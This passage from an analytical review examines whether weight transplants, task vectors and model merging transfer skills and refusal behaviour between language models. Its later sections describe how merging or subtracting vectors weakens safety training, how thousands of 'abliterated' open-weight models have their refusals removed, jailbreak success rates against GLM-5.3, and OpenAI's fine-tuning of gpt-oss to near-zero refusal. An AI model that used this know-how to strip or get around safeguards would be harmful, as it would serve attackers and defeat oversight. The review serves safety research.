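| With A's update | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| With B's update | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| With C's update | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| With D's update | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| With E's update | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

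D's update made E slightly better than E's own fine-tuning did, but A's update cut E's score from 65.5 to 19.6, even though E is a later stage of the same model. A common ancestor is therefore not enough for an update to transfer well if the recipient has since trained for a long time. The direction of transfer also matters, since C's update helped D and E but their updates did not help C.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred update. Their experiment can't really separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of closeness between models, because the two strongest snapshots were only 6,000 steps apart, while the three weaker ones were about 300,000 steps apart from each other.

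A harmful update could still help with later fine-tuning. E reached 78.6 when it was fine-tuned after receiving A's update, compared with 75.5 from fine-tuning alone. However, A had learned its update from the same examples, so E in effect benefited from them twice.

### Separately pretrained models

Adding an update directly has almost no effect or does harm when the donor and recipient were pretrained separately. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* tested this with two CLIP image models of identical design, pretrained on different collections of images. The recipient's accuracy initially averaged 60.3% across eight classification tasks. Adding the donor's updates directly raised it by 0.28 points. Translating them first with THESEUS, the alignment method derived in the theory section, raised it by 11.1 points with one example per class and 15.2 with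 twenty. Fine-tuning the recipient instead raised it by 32.0 points.

Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. With twenty examples per class, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 57.1% to 94.6%, close to the 99.6% that fine-tuning reached. On traffic signs, it rose from 48.3% to only 65.7%, compared with 98.7% for fine-tuning.

In the paper's test between models of different widths, random updates put through the same translation improved results by less than half a point. The larger improvement from the donor's updates therefore came from what the donor had learned and not from the translation itself.

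*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* repeated these comparisons with its own method, BiCo, which aligns gradients on the output side of each layer. The two papers' average gains, in percentage points over the unmodified recipient, were:

| Difference between donor and recipient | THESEUS, original tests | THESEUS, BiCo paper's tests | BiCo | Fine-tuning (original tests; BiCo paper's tests) |
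|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data only | 11.1 to 15.2 | 5.4 to 6.7 | 13.3 to 17.8 | 32.0; 30.7 |
| Width and pretraining data | 5.8 to 10.7 | 1.6 to 3.8 | 4.1 to 18.9 | 31.6; 35.2 |
| Width and depth | 6.6 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 21.0; 21.8 |

The ranges cover different amounts of alignment data. For the last row, the BiCo paper reports gains of 12.9 for its own method and 4.7 for THESEUS, calculated from a starting average of 70.29. The eight starting scores it lists average 72.96, so the table uses that value instead. At its best, BiCo recovered only about half of the gain from fine-tuning.

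The THESEUS and BiCo papers report very different results for THESEUS. For transfer between models of different widths, the THESEUS paper reports a gain of 7.8 points from 64 images, while the BiCo paper measured 3.8 points from 100, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. The THESEUS paper also tried a range of strengths for each update and reported the best result, whereas BiCo adds its updates at full strength. This probably explains why direct addition gained 0.28 points in the THESEUS paper but lost 7.95 in the BiCo paper, since a search can shrink a harmful update until it has almost no effect. But it can't fully explain the results for THESEUS, which still averaged 71.2% at full strength in the THESEUS paper's own test. The BiCo paper also measured the same recipient at 62.2% before transfer, nearly two points higher than the THESEUS paper did, and the original gains would look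 somewhat smaller against that baseline.

Updates can transfer between models of different depths. To match a 12-layer donor to a 24-layer recipient, the THESEUS paper inserted an extra layer after each of the donor's layers, usually the average of its two neighbours. Stretching the donor this way cut its accuracy to 8.5%, but the update computed from the stretched models still helped the recipient. BiCo simply pairs each recipient layer with the donor layer at the nearest relative position.

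GradFix, the filter that Rinaldi and colleagues built from the recipient's gradient signs, requires models of the same shape. They tested it on language as well as images, using two versions of T5, a language model that reads a text and writes an answer. The donor had only been pretrained, while the recipient had also been trained to follow instructions. On five tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the recipient averaged 43.5%, about what guessing would give. Direct addition lowered this to 42.1%. With 50 examples per class, GradFix raised it to 58.5%, well above the 42.3% from fine-tuning on the same examples but far below the 89.4% from fine-tuning on the full data.

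Rinaldi and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is estimating the right signs for the weight changes. On five image tasks, GradFix reached 64.5% accuracy with one example per class. When they took the signs from the recipient's own fine-tuning and flipped every entry of the donor's update that disagreed, accuracy rose to 92.9%, close to the fine-tuned model's 94.7%. This suggests the sizes of the donor's changes were usable. But the experiment supplied the correct sign for millions of weights, so much of the skill may have come from the recipient's own fine-tuning rather than the donor.

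The THESEUS language test moved updates from T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, to the smaller T5-Large. It used only the part of each model that reads text, kept its weights frozen, and trained a new classifier on top. The score therefore measures how easily a simple classifier can read the answer from the model's internal features, which is a weaker result than the model performing the task unaided. With 20 batches of examples, the transferred update raised the average score over five tasks from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 100 batches, the classifier reached 81.9% on the unmodified model, and the update added only 3.9 points. Given enough examples, the classifier could evidently learn most of what it needed from T5-Large's existing features. BiCo's lead in a similar test also shrank, from 12.3 points with 50 examples to 5.0 with 200.

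In the only generative test, a summarisation update raised the score of the recipient model, T5 v1.1, by 36.5% on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries. That gain is relative to a low original score, because T5 v1.1 had received no earlier supervised training.

A transferred update may be most useful as a starting point for fine-tuning. In the image tests between models of different widths, a recipient initialised with THESEUS needed 50 steps of fine-tuning to reach the level that an ordinary recipient reached after 150. Someone with the training data could therefore save steps, but would still have to train the model.

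### From a larger language model to a smaller one

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Neural Incompatibility* (2025), in which Tan, He and colleagues tried to move general knowledge, mathematics and programming between language models of different sizes. The donor was the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and the recipient was the 7-billion-parameter chat version. They first selected weights from the donor and reduced them to the recipient's dimensions with several standard techniques, without aligning the two models. Every combination made the recipient perform worse. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 44.2 to 38.5 with the best technique and to zero with several others.

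Tan and colleagues then developed a method that does align the models. It identifies the donor's most relevant neurons for a task and trains a small separate network, on fewer than 100 examples, to convert their weights into changes for the recipient. The recipient's score on school mathematics rose from 16.1 to 20.5, but its scores on general knowledge and two programming tests rose by less than a point each. The average gain over the four tests was 1.4 points, not the 1.86 given in the paper, which is the total gain divided by three. Tan and colleagues report that finding a good result took repeated experiments because the alignment training had no clear best stopping point.

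Transferring from a more skilled donor model didn't help. On one of the programming tests, the ordinary 13-billion-parameter model scored 18.8, and two programming specialists of the same size scored 47.6 and 56.7. After a transfer from either specialist, the recipient scored 14.0, the same as before. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to extract a rare skill from an expert model.

Tan and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes have incompatible parameters and that successful transfer between them is largely a coincidence, but their experiments don't quite establish this. They extracted pieces of the donor's complete weights, whereas THESEUS and BiCo moved only the difference that fine-tuning had made. The skills differed too, since writing a working program is much harder than choosing one of three labels. None of these studies aligned a programming specialist's task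 vector and moved it to a smaller language model, which would have tested more directly whether size is the obstacle.

*Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), a reply to *Neural Incompatibility*, reports better results on four benchmarks with Llama 2 models. Its method aligns the donor's layer outputs with the recipient's internal features and trains the recipient's layers, one at a time, to match the aligned outputs, without moving any weights. This shows that a larger model can help train a smaller one, but it doesn't refute Tan and colleagues' finding about direct transfer.

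### Long, multi-step skills

Of these studies, *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) came closest to moving a long reasoning skill. It merged DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, with DeepSeek-V3-0324, which answers more concisely. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3 and have 671 billion parameters. In most layers, the MLP consists of parallel "experts". A router sends each token to 8 of the 256 routed experts, and a shared expert processes every token.

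The hybrid, R1T Chimera, combined all the routed experts from R1 with every other part of V3-0324, including the router. Without further training, it performed at about R1's level on a combination of competition mathematics and general conversation, while generating about 40% fewer tokens. By late May 2025 it was in practical use, processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day on one public service.

It is less clear that the experiment moved reasoning from one model into another, because the Chimera is mostly R1, which already had that skill. The design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, including 8 of its 256 routed experts. This implies that the routed experts, which came from R1, hold about 97% of all the weights. R1's share is smaller among the weights that process any one token, at roughly 20 billion of 37 billion. Anyone who wanted the reasoning skill could already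 download R1, so the hybrid's practical gain was shorter output.

Klagges and colleagues also blended the two parents in many proportions, and all the blends worked. Test scores rose gradually as R1's share increased, but the habit of finishing an explicit chain of reasoning before answering appeared abruptly when R1's share passed about 50.4%. A blend's behaviour can therefore change sharply while its ability barely changes, so testing one blend doesn't reliably show how a blend with slightly different proportions will behave.

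*ARM* (2026) more directly targets agents, language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. It merges several agents, each fine-tuned for a different benchmark, in several ways and keeps the merged model that best preserves the neurons each agent relies on. It then transplants more neurons to repair remaining weaknesses, while protecting any neuron that matters for another benchmark. All the agents must come from the same base model.

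The experiments with separately pretrained models include nothing comparable. Their hardest tasks were summarising text, solving school mathematics problems and writing short programs, and performance on the programming tasks barely improved. Most of the language models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Even the competition mathematics that transferred so well between Llama versions consists of self-contained problems with a single answer to check. A project with many steps also requires a model to use tools, detect its own mistakes and change its plan, and a model that receives only part of each ability could fail at any of these.

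## Experiments that moved or weakened safety behaviour

Refusal looks easier to move between models than mathematical or programming skill. A model that has never declined a request can already write "I can't help with that", so a transfer only has to change when it writes that. Researchers have copied refusal into models that lacked it, and have found that merging models can weaken it. These results are much weaker evidence about whether dangerous skills can be moved.

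### Copying refusal into a matched model

In the most direct test, Zong and colleagues at the University of Southern California moved weights from safety-trained models into matched ones without that training. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama. The Qwen donor's safety training used about 15,000 examples. Roughly two thirds were direct harmful requests and the rest were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusal.

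From each of three public collections of harmful prompts, they picked 30 that the donor refused and the recipient answered. They then copied different parts of the donor's weights into the recipient and read every answer by hand. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30:

| Weights copied | Qwen: TwinPrompt | Qwen: SGXSTest | Qwen: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
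|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Lower half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Upper half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Copying the MLP weights restored more refusals than copying the attention weights in all six comparisons. The result is easier to interpret for the Qwen pair, because the Llama donor came from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 while the recipient is listed as the plain base model. The copied Llama weights therefore probably carried general assistant training as well as safety training.

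The prompts were chosen so that the donor refused all 30 and the recipient refused none, which makes a transplant's effect easy to see. Because of this selection, 19 out of 30 is not an estimate of how often the hybrid would refuse harmful requests in general. The models also sample their answers with some randomness, so a recipient that answered a prompt once might refuse it on a second try. The lowest counts for the Qwen pair may therefore include refusals that the transplant did not cause.

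A larger test on the Qwen pair gave a similar result. With 100 harmful prompts, the hybrid refused 61 after the MLP transplant and 8 after the attention transplant. The larger sample reduces the role of chance, but Zong and colleagues selected these prompts by the same disagreement rule, so the test doesn't show that the result extends to unselected prompts.

The model given the Qwen donor's MLP weights refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts in an earlier test and 33 of 100 in the larger one. The attention transplant caused almost no over-refusal. The Llama hybrid showed no over-refusal at first but refused 3 of 18 harmless prompts in another test. Part of what moved was a general readiness to refuse, not only the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

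### How concentrated is refusal?

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. They ran a search that added one block at a time, always choosing the block that raised refusals most. For all six combinations of model pair and test, the search chose layers 8–11 first. They conclude that refusal is concentrated at that depth.

The counts behind this conclusion are small. In the Qwen pair, layers 8–11 restored 7, 3 and 10 refusals on the three tests, but four other blocks also restored 3 each on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, layers 8–11 restored 2, 0 and 1, and no single block restored any refusals on SGXSTest. The search broke both ties by counting safe answers that were not explicit refusals. In the larger Qwen test, layers 8–11 restored 13 refusals out of 100, only slightly more than the 11 from layers 20–23. Copying the upper half of the network, which doesn't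 include layers 8–11, restored 44, while copying the lower half restored 24.

The MLPs' large advantage over attention may come mostly from their size. In the Qwen models, one four-layer MLP block contains about 0.8 billion weights, roughly as many as all the attention parts together. The best block restored 13 refusals out of 100 and the others between 4 and 11, compared with 8 for attention, so there is only weak evidence that MLPs restore more refusals per weight than attention does.

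The effect of copying a block also depends on which other blocks are copied. On TwinPrompt, the Llama pair's eight blocks restored 3 refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. In five of the six searches, adding a block from the safety-trained donor lowered the number of refusals at some point. The Qwen hybrid refused 24 of the 30 TwinPrompt prompts with six blocks and 19 with all seven. On SGXSTest, the Llama hybrid went from 8 refusals to 4 when it received a seventh block.

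Some of these falls are probably chance. Once all seven Qwen blocks are in place, the hybrid is the same model whatever order they were added in, but the paper reports 3, 3 and 6 refusals for the three orders on a separate set of 30 harmless prompts. Differences of a few prompts therefore mean little. The search also chose blocks by their score on the same prompts used for the reported results, which biases those results in favour of partial transplants. In the larger test, adding the last block lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 64 to 61, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 23 to 33. The rise in refusals of harmless prompts is the better reason to think that a partial transplant can be preferable.

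*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that safety has no separate location in a model. It looked for directions in the weights that affect only safety, and found that the directions with a strong effect amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. Harmful and harmless prompts also activated overlapping regions inside the models. These findings make it less likely that someone could extract refusal without affecting anything else. They are compatible with the transplant results, because copying all the MLP weights can move refusal whether or not it has a separate location.

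### Cutting out the weights behind harmful answers

Refusal controls whether a model answers a harmful request. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied what the model needs to produce the answer once refusal fails. They collected harmful answers from models whose refusal they had disabled and estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. They excluded weights that were also important for ordinary tasks and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This pruning removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

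This small cut had a large effect. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. With refusal disabled, pruning lowered this score by 82% in a Llama model and by 95% and 91% in two larger Qwen models, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points. The pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of usable harmful answers. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

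Orgad and colleagues also found that different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights. Weights selected using answers about malware, for example, also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. To keep the test fair, they removed prompts that belonged to both the category used for pruning and the one used for testing.

The separation was imperfect. After pruning, the Llama model refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still usually answered them, but often apologised first. Pruning was also less effective against one jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant. Llama's score on that jailbreak fell only from 0.425 to 0.239.

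Safety training seems to create much of the separation. Orgad and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes checkpoints from each stage of training. They let pruning lower trivia scores by up to ten points and again disabled refusal. After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning could reduce harmfulness by only 38.5%. After the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer better answers over worse ones, the reduction was 94.1%. This suggests that safety training changes more than the habit of refusing. However, the later versions had also been trained for longer, and the study had no controlled comparison to separate the two explanations.

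Orgad and colleagues showed that the 40,000 weights are necessary for producing harmful answers, but the model collapsed when they kept only those weights and set the rest to zero. Bair and colleagues found the same limit with attention heads. These results therefore don't mean that someone could give another model the ability to produce harmful answers by copying those weights into it.

### Steering behaviour with weight arithmetic

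Pruning removes a behaviour, whereas a task vector can turn one up or down. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, refined the task vector for this purpose. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same kind of simple questions. One copy learned from answers that showed a trait, such as flattery, and the other from answers that showed its opposite. They then subtracted one task vector from the other:

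v = τ₊ − τ₋

Suppose a weight rises by 0.05 when the model trains on flattering answers and by 0.03 when it trains on blunt ones. Subtracting the second change from the first removes the shared 0.03, which probably reflects the questions and the format. The remaining 0.02 reflects the difference in behaviour, and v is the set of these differences across all the weights. Adding v to the model, or to another model fine-tuned from it, should make that model more flattering, and subtracting v should make it blunter.

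Fierro and Roger compared this method with activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights. The weight method worked better on tests of flattery that differed from the training questions, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. Fierro and Roger also tried to restore refusal in a model they had trained never to refuse school mathematics problems, using a refusal vector built from a narrow set of extremely harmful requests. Refusal carried over to harmful questions worded like mathematics problems with this vector, but not with activation steering built from the same data. Ordinary training that mixed refusal examples with the mathematics problems also generalised surprisingly far, so the weight method was not the only way to get this result.

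The same vectors can help detect unwanted changes. Fine-tuning on narrowly bad material, such as poor medical advice, sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger measured the angle between each fine-tuned model's weight change and a vector for malicious behaviour. With a few exceptions, they could identify the models trained on such material from the angle alone, without needing examples of their misbehaviour. Orgad and colleagues found compatible evidence by pruning: weights they had linked to this effect in one subject often contributed to it in another. Removing those weights before fine-tuning reduced the spread of bad behaviour, and the model still learned the narrow task. Broad dispositions therefore appear to leave a recognisable trace in the weights, at least in these fairly simple tests.

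*Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with another editing method. Changing a small subset of parameters reduced toxic output by up to 90.0% on one test and 49.2% on another, while leaving general abilities largely intact. As the two figures show, the size of the reduction depends heavily on the test.

Subtracting a safety vector instead of adding it can weaken safety. However, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that subtracting vectors aggressively, even for a good purpose such as removing bias, often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so their results don't show how much ability a strongly steered model keeps.

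### What merging does to safety training

Many people who merge models only want to combine useful skills, but may weaken safety by accident. In an early study of this risk, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods passed on a parent model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. They addressed this by including safety examples in the data that guides the merge, to help preserve safety along with the parents' other skills.

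Merging can also add safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) merged specialist models for medicine and finance with a safety-trained general model from the same family. The merged models were about as safe as the general model and kept the specialist knowledge.

When two models are merged, which one's behaviour survives may depend on how far each one's training moved the weights. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. One copy learned to refuse jailbreaks and refused 88.0% of them. The other learned to grade how harmful medical prompts were, graded 77.0% of them correctly, and refused almost no jailbreaks. Merging the two by four standard methods produced models that refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks but graded at most 12.9%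 of medical prompts correctly.

The problem with these merged models was not a parent that hardly ever refused. The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the changes did not directly oppose each other, but the refusal vector was four to five times larger in every layer. The refusing copy had also trained on about 29 times as many examples as the grader, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on the same number. Three of the merging methods still lost nearly all the grading ability. The fourth recovered some of it, with 20.0% correct, but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. Size therefore matters but does not fully explain the loss. Random guessing among the four grades would score about 25%, so the merged models may often have failed to give a grade at all.

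Blending an assistant with its own base model gives the clearest contrast between a safety behaviour and knowledge. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this for a benign reason. Post-training makes models overconfident, and mixing some of the base model back in makes their confidence more accurate. They also checked what the blends did to safety:

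| Model | Safety score on toxicity (higher is safer) | Hazardous-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, nine blends | 43.2 to 58.2 | 57.2 to 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, assistant | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, nine blends | 57.8 to 59.3 | 60.7 to 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, assistant | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Even the Gemma blend closest to the assistant scored 28 points lower than the assistant on toxicity. A blend in the same proportions, made with the main merging method, kept nearly all of the assistant's ability to follow instructions (76.2 against 77.1) and solve hard mathematics problems (55.1 against 55.8). The safety score therefore fell long before these skills did, but it does not measure refusal. Gemma's safety score was also exactly 43.2 for the base model and the three blends nearest to it, which looks more like a model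 stuck on one kind of answer than a gradual change in toxicity.

Hu and colleagues argue that such merging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no blend is less safe than the base model. Their figures don't quite support the second point, since every Qwen blend scored slightly below the Qwen base model on safety. A larger problem is that they leave out ability. The Gemma base model solved only 16.3% of the hard mathematics problems. A blend that is about as safe as the base model but almost as capable as the assistant could be more useful to a malicious user than either parent.

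*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models that each appear safe can produce an unsafe one when merged, so checking each parent model beforehand does not ensure that the merged model is safe.

### Why a disposition is easier to move than knowledge

In most of these experiments, training had probably already enabled the recipient model to recognise many harmful requests, so a transplant only had to connect that ability to refusal. To give a model a skill it lacks, a transplant would have to supply the knowledge itself, in a form that works with the rest of the network.

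The pruning study gives some direct support for this distinction. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights used to generate harmful answers, the models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples largely restored the answers, although some only looked like harmful instructions and had no usable content. So few examples could hardly have taught the models the underlying subjects, which suggests that most of the knowledge had survived.

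They also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, using trivia questions, but this time the models' ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to their recall of facts. Knowledge seems to be more entangled with the rest of the network than the tendency to give harmful answers is. This is a reason to expect small transplants of knowledge to fail, but it is not proof, because the experiment removed weights rather than copying them. A larger transplant could copy the entangled parts too.

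Refusal is also easier to measure than a complex skill. A reader can usually recognise it in the first sentence, and 30 prompts are enough to reveal a large change. A complex skill takes many steps to reach a correct result, so a transfer that carries over most of them may still score zero. Simple measures of refusal can, however, overstate an edit's success. Orgad and colleagues found that a common test, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, also counted the broken text that their pruned models produced. Unless someone also checks whether the answers are useful, an edit that damages a model can appear to have jailbroken it.

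Dispositions and skills are not always easy to separate. When Lin and colleagues moved a post-training update between versions of Llama, the recipient's scores in competition mathematics rose steeply. Some of that gain may have come from a habit of working through problems step by step, which let the recipient use mathematics it had already learned. Transfers of useful skills may therefore be partly transfers of dispositions, and the most impressive ones may make new knowledge seem easier to move than it is.

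To show that dangerous skills can be transferred, an experiment would need a recipient model that demonstrably lacks the knowledge before the transfer and can use it afterwards. None of the studies of refusal had that design. In the blends that Hu and colleagues tested, both parent models started with nearly the same hazardous-knowledge score. The score's stability therefore shows that merging preserved existing knowledge, but not whether merging could add new knowledge. The harm that someone can do by weakening refusal depends on what the recipient already knows and on how well its safeguards withstand tampering.

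## What released models and developers' own tests show

People have already published thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards removed. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". "Abliterated" usually means that someone has edited the weights to suppress refusal, which requires no further training or donor model.

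### What the labels reveal

The tags show that removing refusal is common, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, because uploaders choose the tags themselves. One uploader says that a modified version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed its restrictions.

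The count also weights a tiny model that can barely write a paragraph the same as one close to the frontier. It misses modified models without such a tag, which could include merged models that lost their refusal behaviour by accident.

A tag also doesn't show how people use a model. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Someone testing the security of their own network may well want answers that a safety-trained model refuses to give. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, nevertheless calls models with their safeguards removed "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks handing out finished models to everyone is different.

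Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, so whether a model is allowed depends on its purpose rather than on whether it refuses requests. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. It left up another modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, which users can download after accepting conditions, and several models that other people advertise for offensive security. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had treated them differently. A rule based on purpose is easy to evade, because an uploader can rewrite a model's description without changing the model's weights.

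### Harm from modified models

The clearest harm so far involves images. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes more than 5,000 image models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media had earlier shown that people were using Civitai, another model-sharing site, to create non-consensual pornography. When Civitai banned the models under pressure from payment processors, its users copied them to Hugging Face. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face had removed some deepfake tools after press investigations but still hosted many others.

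People usually make an image model of this kind by fine-tuning an open one on pictures of the person, which involves no donor model. None of these accounts documents harm from a transplanted or merged capability. That isn't strong evidence that no such harm has happened, because an investigator who traced a cyberattack to a language model would have little reason to ask whether its skills came from one parent model or two.

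It is hard to say how much open-weight models have contributed to cyberattacks of any kind. In autumn 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that there was little public evidence of much change. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed. At the end of October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and not being a cybersecurity expert. The disclosures are an ambiguous sign because defenders also use AI to find flaws.

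There is better evidence about what the models can do. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to lure victims to a malicious website.

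*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they have an interest in that comparison. Lee's finding, from the separate research group Epoch AI, supports their view that the model is highly capable. If both are right, an attacker using GLM-5.3 does not need a donor and may not even need a modified copy.

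### How far open models trail closed ones

If only closed models have a skill, no open-weight model can serve as a donor for it. The lag between closed and open models therefore determines when a donor could first appear.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated this lag for cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it found that recent open models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

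AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, ranging from novice to expert difficulty. On these, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In the second, models had to break into simulated computer networks step by step. One simulation was a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

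Tests on the simulated networks are more like a real attack, although the networks had no active defenders. AISI treats the results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these networks. When a model got stuck, AISI also couldn't tell whether the model lacked a cybersecurity skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Transplanting a cybersecurity skill would probably help only if the model lacked that skill.

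Safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison, occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again a few times. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than its estimate.

Two other organisations made similar comparisons. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, but with one from December 2025 in overall ability. The open model was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch AI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI made using an index of several cybersecurity tests.

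| Source | Open model | Closed models at about the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

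The larger gap in the last row doesn't mean open models have fallen further behind, because Epoch counted back from late October and AISI counted back from each open model's release. GLM-5.3 was available by mid-September, so AISI's method would reduce Epoch's figure by at least a month. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

These estimates describe the best open models, and others can be much weaker, even when new. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

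Closed models have also kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network had stronger security than the earlier ones, and AISI had not planted a way in. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result measures their capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

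If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 has since scored 160 on Epoch's index, two points below GPT-5.5, one of those closed models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

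A developer can estimate what tampering might achieve by tampering with its own model before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

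They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on GPQA, the science test used in several of the transfer experiments. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

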